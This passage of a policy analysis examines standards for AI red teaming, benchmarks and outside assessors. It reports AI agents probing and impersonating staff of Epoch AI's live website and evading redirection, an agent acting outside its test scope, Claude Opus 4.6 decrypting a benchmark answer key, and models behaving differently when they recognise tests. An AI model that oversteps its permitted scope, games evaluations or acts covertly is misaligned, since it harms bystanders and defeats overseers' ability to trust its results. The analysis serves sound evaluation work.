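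The chatbot could therefore still leak a balance in about 1 per cent of attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in the next 100 attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though the bank could truthfully advertise that 300 attacks had failed. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

Even this is optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal. They also reuse and share what works, so an attack that took a hundred tries to find may then succeed almost every time. And because they look for the weakest point, the average failure rate across all kinds of attack may be a poor estimate of the rate for the kind they choose.

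Testers also break the assumption when they repeat themselves, which makes the company's result look stronger than it is. If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas, each in ten slightly different wordings, and all ten wordings always succeeded or failed together, the bank would have only 30 independent results. The same calculation would then allow a failure rate as high as 9.5 per cent. A small group of workers made most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, so this kind of repetition is a realistic worry. An outsider who knows only that "0 of 300" attacks worked can't tell whether the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent or nearly 10. A standard could reduce the confusion by requiring reports to give the number of distinct approaches as well as the number of attempts, and by letting a reviewer check the logs to see whether the approaches were distinct.

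### Repairing, retesting and living with flaws

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that an organisation record each finding, rank it by risk, make a change and check that the change has not caused a new problem. The paper describes red teaming without this follow-up as "merely a performative exercise". An organisation does not have to remove every risk its testers identify, but a standard can require it to record which ones it accepted, who decided and why.

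The standard should have a separate rule for retests. After the bank repairs its chatbot, a good retest would change the language, the relative and the document, as an attacker would, rather than resend the same forged certificate and close the case when the chatbot refuses it. It would also include requests from widows with genuine certificates, because a chatbot that turns all of them away still has a problem. Somebody other than the engineer who made the repair should run the retest.

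In ordinary software, a small change to the code often closes a security hole, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have known for more than a decade that small alterations to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress in preventing this. A rule requiring that companies fix every flaw found before launch would either keep such systems off the market permanently or encourage companies to call a partial fix complete.

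Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class, recording each instance separately, and adding other defences around the model that make an attack harder. The bank, for instance, could block the chatbot from looking up any balance until the customer has logged in, so that a fooled chatbot would have nothing to reveal. An outsider can also check such a barrier much more easily than a claim that the model has learned to recognise forgeries.

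### What to publish and whom to tell

The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and Sinha examined. They released the full set of attacks from one and a selection from the other two. Organisers considered the details of national security tests too sensitive to publish. That secrecy is easy to defend, but it leaves the public relying on the company's summary.

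As a compromise, AI Evaluator Forum proposes that a company may ask an evaluator to black out material for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This would rule out redactions that merely spare the company embarrassment, provided that someone other than the company decides which redactions qualify. The time limit works well for a flaw that the company can fix within weeks, but poorly for a biological weapon recipe that will be just as dangerous next year. For such material, a standard would do better to let a government agency or a security-cleared reviewer read the unredacted version.

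A flaw in one model may also affect competitors' models, so testers may need to tell more than one company. Cybersecurity handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately warns the software's makers, the two sides agree on a period for repairs, and the details are then made public. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt this practice, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a team and the system's owner agree on the rules before the attack begins, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers may leave out what teams do in private, but each field could evidently learn from the other.

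Sinha and colleagues expect the routine to need longer repair periods and involve more parties, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies. Other researchers would prefer separate reporting centres for AI flaws because they think cybersecurity's habits could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or the software around it. This argument is persuasive for a case like the bank's, where the leak involves both, but less so for a chatbot that gives a distressed user harmful advice, because there is no intruder and a security team may not recognise the problem as its own.

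Companies have begun to publish reports under rules they wrote themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models act against its intentions. The reports give outsiders real cases to study, but the scheme is not yet shared, because OpenAI decides what qualifies and its competitors do not have to record the same details about similar incidents.

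All these arrangements assume the company knows the tester. A researcher who works without an invitation may break the company's terms of use and risk a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour that would protect against both. The company could attach conditions, for example that the researcher stop once the flaw is clear, leave real customers' data alone and report the flaw privately first.

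The study of instructions shows how the lack of a general safe harbour can limit independent testing. Feffer and colleagues had permission to test one proprietary model family. They asked several other companies for permission to attack their closed models, but none replied. The researchers left those models out, so the companies avoided independent scrutiny without having to threaten anybody. AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but its letter concerns evaluators whom a company has already given access.

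A safe harbour can waive only the company's own claims against a tester. It can't waive the claims of a third party whose website the test damages, and it can't bind a public prosecutor.

### The standards that exist

No existing standard covers a whole red-teaming exercise. The US government came closest to commissioning one in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI directed federal agencies to write red-teaming guidelines. NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, recommends red teaming and describes several kinds of team, but it sets no minimum effort or pass mark. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That year, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were developing a red-teaming part of ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI.

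Governments have made more progress on evaluation in general. The Singapore AISI guide that leaves out red teaming comes from a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network formed in November 2024 and has since shifted its focus to the science of measuring AI. Leaving out red teaming is understandable, because a fixed set of questions is much easier to standardise across ten governments than a search that depends on the testers' imagination.

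Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum points to AEF-1, a standard for the terms on which outsiders evaluate a company, and names METR among the early adopters. AEF-1 covers matters such as independence and openness, so it could determine who may see the bank's logs, but a separate rule would still have to set the minimum number of days of testing.

Some researchers doubt that there is much to check yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could prove false. Her objection is strong for the risk she is writing about, that humans lose control of AI, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to seize control. It is weaker for more familiar harms, since one good tester can refute a claim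 like "no customer can obtain another customer's balance". A standard could start with such claims. Where nobody yet knows what a passing result would look like, it could require only a full account of how testers searched for problems.

Standardisation could also make red teaming worse. Feffer and Sinha cite an older warning from security research that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. An engineer who expects a penalty for every flaw has a reason not to tell testers where to look. If a standard rewarded short lists of findings, companies would also have a reason to hire weak testers. The safest design would judge a company on whether it searched properly and dealt with what it found. It would penalise launching with a known serious flaw or hiding one, but not the number of flaws found.

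### When the test itself causes harm

Red-teaming standards needed few rules to protect bystanders when the attackers were people typing into a chatbot. Tests of AI agents need more, because an agent with internet access can act outside the test. In October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by another organisation, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and states that nobody gained access to private data.

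*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, by the commentator Neely (2026), describes how Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that were not there. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real site twice. In its own account, Trajectory Labs acknowledged a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

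Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators, which Neely summarises as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Trajectory Labs could have asked Epoch for consent, but no evaluator can ask every website that an agent might visit. In practice, the consent rule would have to require evaluators to confine an agent to systems whose owners have agreed.

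The monitoring rule would need to name a person with the power to stop the test, and a backup for when that person is away. An automatic stop would also help, since an agent can make many attempts while a supervisor is reading the log. Trajectory Labs noticed enough to redirect its agents, but they still got back to the live site, so a monitor who can only redirect an agent isn't enough.

Government testers have also had trouble counting independent failures. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July 2026. Because those actions were not independent, dividing 10 by 122 would give a misleading estimate of how often agents act outside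 the permitted scope.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the activity ended. That delay may be acceptable for a harmless probe but much too long for a stolen password, so a reporting rule needs a deadline tied to severity. It should also require telling the owner of the affected system first, because the owner can still limit the damage. OpenAI has said it will set clearer rules for stopping tests and reporting incidents, and will bring together government institutes, evaluators and other laboratories to agree on shared practices.

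Some precautions take much less effort. For one test, the evaluation company Irregular invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to a human mistake and says that it led models to consider attacking the real domain in a small fraction of cases. A standard could require evaluators to use only addresses that they own or that the internet's administrators have set aside for testing. An outside reviewer could check compliance in minutes.

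Neely draws an optimistic lesson from the Epoch case. No regulator made either organisation publish, and he believes each behaved well because it knew the other would publish. He also concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The pressure he describes depends on a victim who notices the intrusion and has the skill to investigate it. Epoch met both conditions, but a small shop whose website had the same intrusion might have seen only some odd traffic, and would have learned the cause only if the evaluator chose to tell it.

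## Whether a benchmarking standard can make results comparable

Benchmark results are easier to compare than red-teaming results because every model is given the same questions. But two testers can still publish very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, because scores also depend on what software the testers put around the model, how many tries they allow and how they mark the answers. Companies usually make these choices themselves.

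### How a score is made

Scoring how well the hypothetical bank's chatbot protects customers' data takes five stages, and a standard has to specify something at each one.

| Stage | What the bank does | What a standard has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Decides what "protects data" means | The definition, and the claim the score will support |
| Tasks | Writes 200 requests for other people's details | Where the items come from, who has seen them and how many are faulty |
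| Elicitation | Gives the chatbot instructions, tools and time | The model version, prompts, tools, number of tries and budget |
| Scoring | Judges whether each answer leaked anything | The marking rules, and how often two markers agree |
| Reported number | Publishes 98 per cent | The number of items, the margin of error and a list of all runs |

Small marking decisions can change the score. If the chatbot refuses to reveal a balance but adds that it is "under £100", one marker may count the answer as a refusal and another as a leak. Marking six such answers out of 200 differently would change the score by 3 percentage points.

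Outsiders have particular trouble reconstructing the elicitation, meaning how developers used prompts and tools to draw out a model's abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives separate forecasts for agents with basic prompts and tools and for agents whose developers had optimised both. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the forecast success rates for early 2026 were 54 and 87 per cent respectively. A company selling a coding assistant would want to publish the higher figure. But if it were testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks, it might prefer a lower score, which would make a release easier to justify. A standard therefore needs to set a minimum elicitation effort for tests of dangerous capabilities.

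### When a lead is too small to count

If a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 85 per cent. With another 200 questions of the same kind, it would probably score a little higher or lower. The usual margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points either way. A rival that scores 88 per cent is therefore not shown to be better. The margin on the difference between the two is about 6.7 points, so the rival could be nearly 4 points worse or nearly 10 points better. The testers would need about 1,000 questions before a 3-point lead counted. The earlier gap between the bank's chatbot and its competitor, at 98 and 90 per cent, is large enough to count with 200.

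Publishing each model's results on individual questions would often show more easily whether a lead is real. Suppose the rival got the same 170 questions right as the first model, plus six more. If the models were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same model only about 3 per cent of the time, so the lead would probably be real. But if the rival got 18 questions right that the first model got wrong, and the first model got 12 right that the rival got wrong, the lead would still be six questions and could easily be luck. The totals are the same in both cases, so a standard should require the results for each question to be published, or at least let a reviewer see them.

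Researchers often report benchmark scores without a margin of error. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* and found that only about 16 per cent of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Epoch AI publishes a range for its index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, so a model within a few points of it may be just as capable.

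### How many tries, and with what software

Suppose a model solves a task on 30 per cent of single tries. If the testers allow five independent tries and count any success, it fails only when all five fail:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The model now scores 83 per cent without having improved. If it had to succeed on at least three of the five tries, it would score 16 per cent, and if it had to succeed on all five, only 0.2 per cent. These figures assume that the tries are independent. A model that always solves 30 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 30 per cent under all three rules.

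The right rule for scoring repeated tries depends on what the score is for. A thief can keep asking a bank's chatbot for a customer's balance until the chatbot reveals it, so the bank should test the request many times and count even one leak as a failure. A customer who asks about an overdraft fee needs a correct answer every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much consistency matters for questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of its 544 questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would also have about an 86 per cent chance of getting five independent questions in a row right. The exam was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably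 exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use.

The software around a model, known as a harness, can affect its score more than the number of tries does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on it in November 2026. The model got that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3 per cent.

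In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had found a similar gap for the previous model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also found that the scores vary with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it acts.

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
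| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, best reported | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score did not come from spending more, since the best run with the adapted harness cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 with the standard one.

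The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapted one probably better shows what the model can do with good support. A rule that uses only one score has to specify which harness produces it. If Hassabis's threshold for frontier-class models were 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would face further testing under one harness but not the other. A standard could require both scores, along with the cost, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already plots against each score. Requiring both would roughly double the number of runs, which smaller companies might struggle to pay for.

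### Training on the test

A benchmark overstates a model's ability when its questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions. It gets those 40 right and 112 of the other 160, for a score of 76 per cent. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions.

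In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs that models had memorised a benchmark. They gave models a description of a bug, but none of the program's code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the correct file up to 76 per cent of the time for projects in the benchmark, but at most 53 per cent for projects outside it. Part of the gap may come from general familiarity with popular projects, so the gap does not show how many answers the models had memorised.

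OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had found that leading models could reproduce some of the original code fixes or exact details of the problems, so high scores could partly reflect memorization. It also audited a group of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which could make scores too low.

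The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Replacing them is expensive because experts have to write and check the new ones, and keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a model runs on its developer's servers, because testers have to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for such models "semi-private". A standard could require the developer to delete the questions after a test, but a reviewer would need access to the developer's systems to confirm the deletion.

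### Publishing the best result

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores if it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test several private versions there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

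If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model on the 200-question benchmark, and each would score 85 per cent on average, the best will probably score about 90 per cent by chance alone. The published margin of 5 points does not account for this, because it is calculated as if the company had run one test and reported the result.

Singh and Nan's team wanted the leaderboard to ban withdrawals and limit the number of private versions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of their analysis. But the remedy does not depend on their affiliation or the disputed parts. A company could register each version before a test and publish all the results, as medical researchers register clinical trials. This would reveal some of its plans to competitors, so the company might run fewer public tests.

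Companies also choose which benchmarks and setups to emphasise. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the model's 99.9 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3. The announcement gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. A standard could require every company to report its results, good or bad, on a core set of benchmarks, though companies would then have more reason to tune their models to that set.

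### What the score is supposed to measure

A model can earn a legitimate high score on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks are meant to measure broad ideas, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that they do not clearly define. A test of biology facts, for instance, may reveal little about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, because the novice also needs practical laboratory skills.

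METR's best-known measure has a milder version of this problem. It rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human programmer would take. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, points out that longer tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge. A model that improves on them may have become better at long projects, or it may just know more about machine learning.

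Most benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that they are usually self-contained and easy to verify, whereas workplace goals can change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether a job went well. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) also objects to reading too much into ARC-AGI, because success on it does not prove that a model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite the benchmark's name.

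Simulating the danger more closely gives stronger evidence than an automated benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum describes asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. This measures the help that a safety rule is meant to limit. But the simulation needs recruits, supervisors and safe facilities, so a company can't repeat it for every small update, as it can with an automated test. A standard could use the automated benchmark for routine checks and require the simulation when a score rises above an agreed level. Someone would still need to show that models with low benchmark scores also give novices little help in the simulation.

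### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

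Test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that being aware of an evaluation made the model less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

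Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's ability scores. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice identified the benchmark it was being tested on, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. Two cases out of 1,266 questions hardly changed the score, but both answers would have counted as correct under a standard based only on final answers.

Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for example by building them from records of real conversations, but this raises privacy problems. Realistic tests of agents can also harm outsiders if the agents reach live websites, as Epoch AI's case showed. Reviewers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test, but that reasoning may be incomplete. A fixed, well-known set of questions is also easier for a model to recognise than a new one, so standardisation can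 make this problem worse. A good standard would probably fix how testers write and mark the questions but let the questions change.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Benchmarks can become useless within months. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent, but by November one had scored 100 per cent with an adapted harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

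A benchmark with faulty questions can stop distinguishing between leading models sooner. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the faulty answers can't score much above 93 per cent. The remaining differences between leading models could be noise.

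METR's measure becomes less precise when a model can solve some of its hardest tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the testers had few tasks left that could show the model's upper limit. METR could add longer tasks, but it would also have to time human programmers on them. At its minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to do it.

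A benchmark on which models score near the maximum is a serious problem for any safety rule that depends on low scores. For example, a company could no longer use it to argue that its model is too weak to help with a cyberattack. A standard therefore needs a rule for retiring benchmarks, such as replacing one when several models score above 90 per cent. Testers would also have to run some models on both the old and new versions, so that they could convert a threshold on the old version into an equivalent on the new one.

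### The standards that exist

The main standards efforts cover different stages of benchmarking. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, covers the most because it supplies the prompts, the marking and the final grade. The first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh et al., 2025), tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts, published half for practice and kept the other half secret for official tests. A group of AI models marks the answers, and each system receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

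The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers break the rules, so the test has to be large. Even with a perfect score on the bank's 200 requests, a system's true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The middle grades compare a system with a reference group of other models, so "Good" means about as safe as that group and doesn't show that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The first version also sends only single requests, so it doesn't test whether a persistent attacker might get a different answer after several messages.

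NIST's draft guidance is much broader. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, but it is voluntary and leaves the choice of benchmark to the tester. Two companies could follow it and still publish scores that aren't comparable, though the guidance would make it easier to see why.

STREAM covers only what a company reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, beginning with tests for chemical and biological risks. On its three-page template, a company states what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the company's decisions. A company could fill in the template honestly for a poor test, but a reader would have a good chance of noticing that the test was poor.

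These efforts complement each other fairly well. NIST's guidance could govern how a company runs a test, STREAM could govern how it reports the test, and AILuminate could supply a common test for everyday hazards. No common test exists for the most dangerous capabilities, partly because the questions could help an attacker. None of the three can stop a company from releasing a model with a bad score.

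### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that needs no exam questions at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

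loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Lower values are better.

Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Perplexity has an advantage over most benchmarks because it has kept tracking progress while many of them became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

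OpenAI also published figures for 13 of its models, a disclosure that could help its competitors. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that there was little of it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

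Companies can't yet compare their perplexity figures, because they use different texts and split them into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1 in 64. One treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 64. The other splits it into three tokens, gives each a one-in-four chance and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for every company. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model could memorise it.

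Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, although their loss was almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase also found little difference in OpenAI's own data between the loss of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, which was released almost three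 years later.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Checking would mean reading the company's training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

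The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover what loss misses, but they have the same problems as ordinary benchmarks. The capability scores in Kaplan's argument come from a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic extended with mostly internal tests. Outsiders can't compare them directly with Epoch's public scores, according to an online profile titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development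 inside frontier labs* offers figures on AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements and had acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. A shared measure of loss would still be useful as an early warning, because a sudden fall suggests that a much stronger model may follow.

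Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on perplexity, though they would prefer one that also slowed research into better training methods. Without that slowdown, companies could save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit was relaxed. They support a limit only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies have complied, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

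## Whether outside assessors can be independent of the companies they assess

A third party could judge whether developers had kept to a limit on perplexity only if the developers let it see their training code and data. Most outside assessors of AI models likewise need access, and sometimes money, from the company they are judging. This dependence can lead even an honest assessor to give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

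### Money, access and jobs

Payment is the most obvious source of influence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would forbid any payment that depends on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports such a ban but argues that it isn't enough, because an assessor may still hope that a favourable report will bring the next contract. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and so had a reason to overlook problems.

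Rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so an AI auditor would need income from other work or a more lenient limit.

Access may give a company more influence than money does. An assessor can replace a lost fee with charitable funding, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Developers usually decide on access one release at a time, so an assessor who embarrasses a company may not see its next model. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside four companies might start running without human knowledge or permission.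 It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but customers and legislators would have found the comparisons useful.

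Confidentiality terms bias a report mostly through what it leaves out. An assessor can publish only true statements and still mislead readers if contrary evidence stays secret. METR let the companies redact or anonymise their own information and mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was relevant.

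A company that controls publication can bias the public record even if every assessor is honest and competent. Suppose three assessors examine the hypothetical bank's chatbot, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a serious leak. The chance that at least one of them reports no leak is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

If the bank can choose which report to publish, it will have a clean one to show customers about 50% of the time, compared with 20% if it must publish the report of one assessor chosen in advance. A right to withdraw has a similar effect. METR let companies leave its exercise silently before they approved any of their non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

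The company may also hire the assessor's staff. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on independence, evaluators state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this question misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. It also reports that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the answer on the form was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

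A long waiting period would solve much of this problem but exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could take on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

Influence can also come from a competitor or a donor. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a research company that became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors often worry about catastrophic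 risks from AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over these ties. A donor who fears AI might push an assessor towards alarming findings, while a donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. These conflicts are good reasons for fuller disclosure, but they do not show that any published finding was wrong.

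### The credit-rating comparison

The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit ratings the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators. Organisations that sell bonds usually pay an agency to grade how likely they are to repay the money. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into complicated securities and paid for ratings on them. Agencies gave many of them their highest grades, and investors who relied on those grades lost heavily when borrowers stopped paying.

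AI assessment resembles this in several ways. The company being assessed often chooses the assessor and may pay for the work. Few outsiders can check the result, and a few large clients can provide much of an assessor's income. A bank unhappy with one agency's likely grade could approach another, and an AI company can do the same with assessors.

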